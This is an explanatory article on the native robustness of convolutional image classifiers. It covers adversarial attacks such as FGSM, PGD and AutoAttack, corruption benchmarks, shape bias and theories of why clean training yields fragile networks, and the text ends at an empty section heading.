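# Native robustness of convolutional networks: how far ordinary training data can take them

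## What is native robustness, and how is it tested?

Native robustness is an image classifier's ability to classify altered images correctly after learning only from ordinary ones. The alteration may be a deliberate attack or a change absent from the training photographs, such as sensor noise, fog or compression. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) proposed the term for convolutional neural networks, a long-established family of image classifiers, in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*. Researchers usually make fragile classifiers more robust by generating attacked images during training and teaching the network to classify those as well. Those who study native robustness investigate how robust a network can become without such images.

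Ordinary training alone does not make convolutional networks very robust. Lukasik and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The network classified 91.29% of the test images correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by at most one brightness step out of 255, its accuracy under a strong suite of attacks fell to 10.78%.

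### What a convolutional network computes

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels, so it holds 3,072 values. A convolution layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from each filter form a new grid, called a feature map, whose entries are large where the local pattern matches the filter.

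The weights determine which patterns a filter passes. A 3×3 filter with nine equal positive weights averages its neighbourhood, so it keeps broad shapes and smooths away fine detail. A filter whose weights alternate in sign and sum to zero outputs zero on a uniform patch and responds strongly to edges and fine texture. The first filter passes low spatial frequencies (slow changes of brightness across the image), and the second passes high ones.

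A layer usually has several input channels and many output channels. If x_d is input channel d, and W_{s,d} is the filter that connects it to output channel s, the layer computes

$$y_s = \sum_{d} W_{s,d} * x_d,$$

where the star stands for the sliding multiply-and-add. In ResNet-9, another network in the same experiments, the first layer turns three colour channels into 64 feature maps and therefore has 64 × 3 × 9 = 1,728 filter weights. A normalisation step then rescales each map, and a simple non-linear function, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero.

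The network also shrinks the maps between some of its layers, which is called downsampling. It can do this with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block, or with a strided convolution, which applies its filter only at every second position or so. Downsampling can cause aliasing, where patterns too fine for the smaller grid reappear on it as false coarse ones. ResNet-9 has eight convolution layers, and its pooling steps shrink the maps from 32×32 to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4. A last pooling step leaves 512 numbers, and a final layer turns these into one score per class, called a logit.

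The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 means about 0.69.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines "slightly" using a distance measure and a limit ε, the perturbation budget. For a correctly classified image x, the threat model is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x, and any image in that set that the model puts in another class is an adversarial example.

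Most papers measure an attacker's change with one of two distances. The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each of the 3,072 values by up to eight brightness steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an L2 budget lets an attacker make a few large changes or many small ones.

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) and *VanillaBench* (2026) still use the ImageNet budget. Lukasik and colleagues point out that these budgets are disputed because they produce easily detectable perturbations, and on most datasets they test at 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an earlier reason to care about budgets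 that small in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They observed that 8-bit images discard all information below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to finer changes.

### The worst small perturbation

How much damage can a budget of 1/255 do? For small changes, calculus gives a direct answer. Let L(x) be the loss on image x, and let g be its gradient with respect to the image: g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as colour value i rises. Adding a small perturbation δ changes the loss to approximately

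$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under the maximum norm, the attacker can choose each δ_i freely between −ε and +ε, whatever the other values do. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as it can be. Where g_i is positive the attacker adds ε, and where it is negative the attacker subtracts ε. Each value then contributes ε|g_i|, and so

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

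The quantity ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, is its L1 norm.

Suppose a network classifies a CIFAR-10 image correctly with probability 0.9, and the 3,072 gradient entries have an average size of 0.05 (a number chosen for illustration). The L1 norm of the gradient is then 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6. With ε = 1/255, which changes each colour value by at most one step, the loss rises by 153.6/255, or about 0.60, from 0.11 to 0.71. The probability of the correct class drops from 0.9 to about 0.49.

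Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the loss. If each value is equally likely to go up or down by 1/255, the effects mostly cancel. The expected change in the loss is zero, and if all the gradient entries are equally large, the standard deviation of the change is about 0.011. The deliberate perturbation raises the loss by √3,072, or roughly 55, times that standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise found that training with zero-mean noise is a very inefficient way to protect against attacks.

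They argued more broadly that the effect comes from the number of inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each input stays the same. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the shift would be 49 times as large if the weights stayed the same size. In real networks, they don't. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before training begins, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the input dimension. The shift would then be seven times as large, so larger images would still be more vulnerable.

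### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the derivation above into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and adds ε·sign(g) to the image. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is exactly the worst perturbation. It raised the error rate for telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, and their gradient can change direction after a small step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible attack.

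Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD projects the image back into it. Under the maximum norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

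That proved too hopeful for many later defences. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy approaches zero, and in finite-precision arithmetic it can be exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust, which is one form of gradient masking.

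AutoAttack, their replacement, combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine target classes;
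- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

The first three are white-box attacks, which need full access to the model, and Square Attack is a black-box attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein present the suite as the minimal test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, so an AutoAttack score is an upper estimate of robustness.

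Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. At ε = 1/255, the ordinarily trained ResNet-20 has a robust accuracy of 50.49% under FGSM, 30.92% under PGD with 40 steps, and 10.78% under AutoAttack, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate its robustness more than fourfold. Lukasik and colleagues omit AutoAttack results on ImageNet because their models score 0% at this budget without adversarial training.

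### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the expected loss over images x and labels y. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each image first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those with a maximum norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the examples the attack finds. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels. Each step needs new adversarial examples because old ones stop working as the network changes. Training against FGSM uses the same formula but replaces the inner maximum with the one-step linear solution.

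If the inner maximum really is small for an image, no perturbation in S can do it much harm. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S, and someone has to choose S before training starts. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* reports that adversarially trained ImageNet models score 8.5 to 20 percentage points below ordinarily trained models of the same architecture.

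### Common corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built test sets for image changes such as fog and motion blur. These changes exceed a small L∞ bound, and no adversary chooses them. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over a set of corruptions chosen without regard to the model, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small region around an image.

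ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and four are contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, making 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, and both have four extra corruption types for further experiments.

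Some corruptions are harder than others, so the standard ImageNet-C score compares each model with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E_{s,c} is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} .$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the ratio of a model's error rate to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and given in per cent. A model that misclassifies 40% of foggy images where AlexNet misclassifies 80% has a corruption error of 50 for fog. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better.

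A model can improve its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before taking the ratio and so measures how much accuracy the model loses on corrupted images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose, which suggests that robustness itself declined.

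Papers also differ in what they call corruption error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mCE and the plain average error, but many papers give only one. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) gives an mCE of 53.2 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, while Lukasik and colleagues give a corruption error of 41.92 for a version they trained themselves, which has slightly lower clean accuracy. The second figure is most likely a plain average. The two figures would be consistent if AlexNet misclassified about 79% of the corrupted images.

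Lukasik and colleagues report mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over all corruptions and severities. Their ordinary ResNet-20 scores 67.96%, but its accuracy varies widely by corruption. At the highest severity, it classifies 85.54% of images correctly after a brightness change but only 23.77% under Gaussian noise.

### The cue-conflict test

A network's accuracy does not show which features it relies on. A photograph of a cat contains both the cat's outline and its fur, and either may be enough to classify it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which redraws one image in the texture of another, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images, 80 for each of 16 categories, from object and texture pictures that all four of their test networks had classified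 correctly. People and networks then sorted the images into the same categories.

Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Human observers scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and AlexNet 42.9%. The calculation excludes answers that match neither, so a high shape bias can coexist with poor accuracy. There were many such answers, because a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

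The images themselves have drawn criticism because, in most of them, the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape is only a set of contours. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that turned the background white and then gradually restored the texture there. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to how much of the background had returned. The test is better for comparing two networks on the same images than for measuring how strongly any one network prefers texture in general.

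### The definition and its limits

Lukasik and colleagues call a model natively robust if it learns robust behaviour directly from conventional training data. They expect three things of such a model. Attacks with very small budgets should not easily fool it, even though its training included no attacks. It should withstand common corruptions of low severity. And it should classify objects by shape more than by texture, as people do.

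The authors add that nobody should expect a natively robust model to match one optimised for a specific threat. Adversarial examples remain foreign to it, and adversarial training can still improve it. They defend this weaker goal by arguing that training against every possible change does not scale. Someone would first have to describe all the changes, which may be impossible for a task such as driving, and even then training could cover only a finite sample of them.

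Their own corruption tests are harsher than the definition requires, since the CIFAR-10-C mean includes all five severities. The third expectation, shape bias, differs from the others because it is evidence about how a network classifies. A network could rely on shape and still fail under noise, so its accuracy on altered images has to be measured separately.

### Which training data count as ordinary?

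Almost nobody trains on unaltered photographs. For CIFAR-10, Lukasik and colleagues randomly flip training images and crop them after adding a four-pixel border. For ImageNet, they use the default augmentations of ConvNeXt-Tiny, which may include more than flips and crops. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training with mixtures of random image operations, treats flips and crops as standard preprocessing and counts only additional augmentation as a method.

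Additional data augmentation can alter images a great deal. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes several common techniques. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another, and Random Erasing covers a patch with zeros or random noise. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or changing its brightness. Brightness is also one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

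In their rules for the ImageNet-C corruption benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but explicitly allow other distortions, including uniform noise. A network trained on noisy images can therefore be a legitimate entry, but its score provides little evidence of native robustness because its training data already contained corrupted examples.

Native robustness is robustness that a model learns from ordinary training data, without attacked or corrupted examples. Clean training is training on ordinary images with at most routine augmentation, such as flips and crops. Training on images with added noise or blur does not count as clean, and neither does training on images redrawn in the style of paintings, which Geirhos and colleagues used to raise shape bias. Mixup and CutMix are harder to classify because they imitate neither an attack nor a camera fault,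 yet produce pictures that no camera would take. They go beyond clean training, and a gain made with them is evidence of native robustness only if the baseline used the same augmentation.

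## Why does ordinary training produce fragile networks?

A small perturbation does great damage when the loss has a large gradient with respect to the image. This explains how an attack works, but not why clean training produces networks with such large gradients. Researchers have looked for the cause in the features that ordinary images contain, the number of images, and the training algorithm. The cause matters for native robustness because, if ordinary images do not contain enough information to pick out a robust classifier, the missing information has to come from another source.

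### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that fragile networks have learned something true about their training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

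$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify unaltered images but becomes unreliable when the images are perturbed. Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the loss on unaltered images, whether or not the feature is robust.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set. For each image, they chose a target class, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinarily trained network assigned the image to that class, and labelled the altered image with it. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

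If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. It scored 63.3% when the target classes were random, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

In the random version, the perturbation may add a trace of the target class's robust features, which could help explain the networks' accuracy. A second version addresses this by choosing the target with a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, is labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible dog shapes would then call real dogs cats and do badly on the test. Networks trained on this version still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

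Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response as x in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The ordinary training procedure can therefore produce a robust network from suitable data. This robustness is not native, though, because the adversarially trained network had already determined what the new images would contain.

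An example with numbers chosen for illustration shows why the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose an image has two independent, normally distributed features. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it separates the classes better even though its values are much smaller. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the second feature's average in each class and cut accuracy to about 8%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% with one. Training on more images of the same kind would only estimate the fragile weights more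 precisely.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example need not exploit a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The relabelling experiment establishes that predictive, fragile features exist and that networks learn them, but not what share of all adversarial examples they explain. Many of these fragile features may be fine texture, a possibility that the frequency experiments test directly.

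### How many images does robustness need?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of training examples needed for clean and for robust accuracy. Its main model has two classes in d dimensions. An example of class y is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically of size 1, while σ may be as large as a small constant times d^{1/4}.

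In this model, a single labelled example (x, y) is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies each new example by the sign of its inner product with w. The noise may be much larger than the signal in any one coordinate, but the signal adds up over thousands of coordinates while the noise largely cancels.

An attack undoes that advantage. With n examples, the natural estimate of θ is the average

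$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i ,$$

whose coordinates still contain noise of standard deviation σ/√n. The score in favour of the correct class averages about d, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. When noise dominates w, this norm is roughly 0.8dσ/√n. The attack therefore cancels the average score if n is below about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can grow in proportion to √d, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d.

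That rough calculation agrees with their theorems. For constants c and c′, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c' .$$

The averaging rule above gives the upper bound for budgets between d^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4. When θ is random, any learning algorithm given fewer examples than the lower bound has a robust error close to one half. Going from CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 ImageNet pictures would multiply the number of examples needed for robust accuracy by seven, up to the logarithmic factor, while one example would still be enough for clean accuracy.

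In this model, a learner who knew θ could build a classifier that withstands perturbations within any budget well below 1, but a small sample is not enough to estimate θ that precisely. With enough ordinary data, the averaging rule becomes robust, and this robustness is native because the rule uses no adversarial examples.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1, and each class is a fixed pattern with some values randomly flipped. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 doesn't need the extra examples, because rounding erases any perturbation smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues had in mind MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. On MNIST, adding a thresholding layer gave nearly state-of-the-art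 robustness at ε = 0.1. The layer builds in the assumption that pixels are close to black or white, which the network would otherwise have to learn.

For colour photographs, the evidence is indirect. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It classified almost all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones. In a similar experiment on MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy was small. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their theorem cannot confirm this because it concerns Gaussian data and gives the rate at which the required amount of data grows, not the number of photographs needed.

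### When training misses a robust network

Even when the training images do allow a robust solution, the optimiser may settle on another. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and the tendency of gradient descent to end at some of these solutions more than others is its implicit bias. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitely small steps. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer and the logistic loss, earlier theorems show that once gradient flow classifies the training set correctly with a low enough loss, the direction of the weights θ converges to a stationary point of

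$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where N_θ(x) is the network's output. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class. For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the examples, so small weights and L2 robustness go together.

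With a hidden layer they can conflict, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their introductory example works in any even dimension. In dimension 100, it has 100 training points, half in each class, and each point has the value 10 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. One network gives each point its own neuron with weight 0.2 and a bias of −1, so the neuron outputs 1 for its point and stays well below its threshold for the others. Another network uses weights of 0.1 and no bias. Its neurons also output 1 for their own points, and its smaller weights make it better under the criterion above.

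The first network withstands any perturbation of Euclidean length below 5. In the second, every other neuron is exactly at its threshold. Adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the other class switches on 50 neurons, each of which lowers the score by 0.04, so the score falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 0.4 × √50, or about 2.83. In 10,000 dimensions, the first network would withstand any perturbation shorter than 50, but a perturbation of length 2.83 would still make the second misclassify the input.

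The general theorem assumes m training examples of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, with a fixed fraction in each class. A robust network exists for such data, and only perturbations of order √d can change its answers. Yet in every network that satisfies the stationarity conditions, a single perturbation of order √(d/m) flips the answer for every training example when it is added to examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other. The proof requires m to stay below a limit, but in experiments on random synthetic data, Vardi and colleagues went far beyond it and found the same fragility in at least 92% of the examples. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden neurons were about equally fragile.

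### Clustered data in small numbers

That theorem concerns training examples, whereas robustness usually means robustness on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the argument to test data in which each class contains several clusters. It assumes k nearly orthogonal cluster centres of length √d, each surrounded by Gaussian noise. Gradient flow then leads to networks that classify new examples accurately, but perturbations of order √(d/k) change nearly all of those classifications. Some networks with one hidden layer withstand perturbations up to √d/8 on the same data.

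The case of four clusters is small enough to work by hand. It is convenient to use the scaling of Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, where each centre has length 1. Let cats and dogs form the class "animal", and cars and ships the class "vehicle", with each kind at 1 on its own axis. A network that has learned only the average animal and the average vehicle computes

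$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4)$$

and answers "animal" if the result is positive. A typical cat, at (1, 0, 0, 0), scores 1. Lowering the two animal coordinates by 0.25 and raising the two vehicle coordinates by 0.25 gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. That perturbation has length 0.5, and any longer step in the same direction turns the cat into a vehicle.

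A second network responds to each kind separately and squares the responses:

$$G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)^2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)^2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)^2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4)^2 .$$

The perturbed cat scores 0.5625 − 0.125 = 0.4375 and is still classified as an animal. The shortest path to the boundary now goes halfway towards a single vehicle cluster, a distance of about 0.71.

With 100 clusters, 50 in each class, a perturbation of length 0.1 fools the averaging network. The attacker changes each coordinate by 0.01, and the 50 changes on each side add up. In the squared network, 50 changes of 0.01 contribute 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, so its limit stays at 0.71. For K clusters, Min and Vidal give the two thresholds as 1/√K and √2/2. Both networks classify clean examples well, so the difference doesn't show up in clean accuracy.

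Frei and colleagues point to an even simpler robust classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training example. If the clusters are tight, it resists perturbations of order √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for robust classification, but gradient flow does not use it.

Their theorem offers another reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to useful but fragile features that different networks all learn. In the clustered model, the transferable direction is instead a sum of cluster centres. Each centre is a good feature by itself, and the fragility comes from combining them.

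### Changing what training finds

Min and Vidal changed the neuron. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, computes

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle x,w\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} ,$$

which for an input of length 1 equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. In the four-cluster example, a neuron that points halfway between cats and dogs has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With p = 3 it responds to either at only half the strength of an ordinary ReLU. A neuron aimed at cats loses nothing when it meets a cat.

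This changes the early phase of training, when the neurons are still small and mainly turn towards directions in the data. With p = 1, all the examples of a class that activate a neuron pull on it equally, so it drifts towards their average. With p ≥ 3, the examples nearest in angle pull hardest, so it tends to settle on one cluster. Min and Vidal proved this tendency for training sets made up of the exact cluster centres, but only conjectured what the fully trained network would look like. Networks trained to sort MNIST digits into odd and even became more robust as p increased, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The neurons had not learned individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain.

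In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved half of the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks, under slightly different conditions. They assume exactly orthogonal clusters, small random initial weights and a fixed output layer. Under these assumptions, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights a nearly equal mixture of its class's cluster centres, which they call feature averaging.

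Li and colleagues propose training with finer labels. If the network is trained to predict the cluster ("cat", "dog", "car", "ship") and its predictions are then merged into two classes, it withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible. This counts as native robustness because the images stay the same, although someone has to supply the extra labels. They also report improvements on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

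Finer class names alone do not remove the fragility. ImageNet's classes include many separate breeds of dog, yet the ordinarily trained networks in Lukasik and colleagues' study had no robust accuracy left at 1/255. Li and colleagues suspect that real networks average in more complicated ways, for example by merging many meaningful local parts into one fragile feature. If so, the labels would have to describe an object's parts as well as its kind.

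Min and Vidal (2025) have since proved the other half of the conjecture in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They show that for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds a classifier as robust as any accurate classifier can be, without training on adversarial examples.

Adversarial training also has an implicit bias. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression under L∞ attacks, gradient descent converges towards the direction with the largest robust margin. The paper also improves on the convergence rate of earlier work. Because the training loss includes the attack, the optimiser's bias towards large margins favours robustness. This result covers only linear classifiers.

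### How close are the theorems to convolutional networks?

The fragility theorems of Vardi, Frei and Li and their colleagues all concern fully connected networks with one hidden layer and two classes. A ResNet has many convolution layers, with normalisation and downsampling between them. The results from Vardi's and Frei's groups also describe a limit that training approaches only slowly. To get near it, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which takes much longer than is usual for an image classifier.

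The data assumptions are further from practice. Frei and colleagues require

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1\Big) \;\le\; \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1}{10},$$

where μ_i are the cluster centres and σ is the noise level. Take d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and exactly orthogonal centres. With σ = 1 the condition allows fewer than one cluster, and it still does at the size of an ImageNet picture. With very tight clusters, σ = 1/√d, it allows nine at the CIFAR-10 size. The experiments of Vardi and colleagues suggest that the effect itself reaches well beyond what the proofs cover, but those experiments used random points and not photographs.

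Raw photographs do not form orthogonal clusters either. Two pictures of the same dog against different backgrounds can differ in almost every pixel. Such clusters are more plausible in the internal features of a trained network. Min and Vidal tested pReLU on features from a pretrained ResNet-152, and it helped again. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) seek guarantees from the same kind of structure. But robustness in feature space does not by itself protect an image classifier, because a tiny change to the pixels can change the features greatly.

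### Missing information or a missed solution

These explanations call for different remedies. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, a small training set does not determine a robust classifier, so no optimiser can find one reliably. The learner needs more examples or a correct assumption about the images, such as the rounding step for black-and-white digits. More images cannot solve the related problem of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because those features help predict the labels as much as the robust ones do. Someone has to specify which changes to an image should not affect the classification. Adversarial training does this with a perturbation set, while a filter penalty or a smoothing layer does it through the design of the network.

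In the clustered model, the training set is enough to construct a robust classifier, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, but gradient descent produces a fragile one. Adding images from the same clusters or widening the network would not fix this. Changing the activation function or the labels can make the network robust without any new images.

On CIFAR-10, both the training method and the data seem to limit robustness. Adversarial training starts from the same photographs and labels as clean training but reaches far higher robust accuracy, so clean training must be missing robust solutions that the network can represent and could learn from those photographs. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is also about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, which suggests that the photographs do not fully determine a robust classifier even when training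 optimises for robustness. A better architecture or optimiser could therefore make cleanly trained networks more robust, but probably only up to a limit set by the data and the assumptions built into the network.

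## Do fragile networks rely on fine detail?

Designing a network to ignore certain changes to an image makes it more robust only if those changes are the right ones. Several native methods are based on the assumption that clean training makes networks depend too much on high spatial frequencies, such as edges and fine texture, and that robust networks depend more on low ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10 largely support this assumption. Results on ImageNet, and on corruptions such as fog, fit it less well.

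### Splitting an image into frequencies

Any row of pixels is a sum of cosine waves. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, find the waves with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. For N brightness values x₀ to x_{N−1}, the coefficient of frequency k is

$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{ for } k>0 .$$

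The discrete cosine transform of four pixels with brightness 10, 8, 4 and 2 gives the coefficients 12, 6.31, 0 and −0.45. The first reflects the average brightness, the second the gradual change from light to dark, and the last the fastest alternation possible across four pixels. Photographs likewise have most of their contrast at low frequencies.

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 1 can add 1, −1, 1 and −1 to get 11, 7, 5 and 1, which changes the last coefficient from −0.45 to 1.40. A classifier that used the sign of that coefficient would now give the wrong answer. The attacker can also move the second coefficient by up to 1.85, but that only lowers it to 4.46. A change of this size is small compared with the coarse pattern and large compared with the fine one, which is the basic reason to expect that relying on low frequencies would help.

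In two dimensions, each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Many of the experiments use the closely related Fourier transform.

### What networks learn from each band

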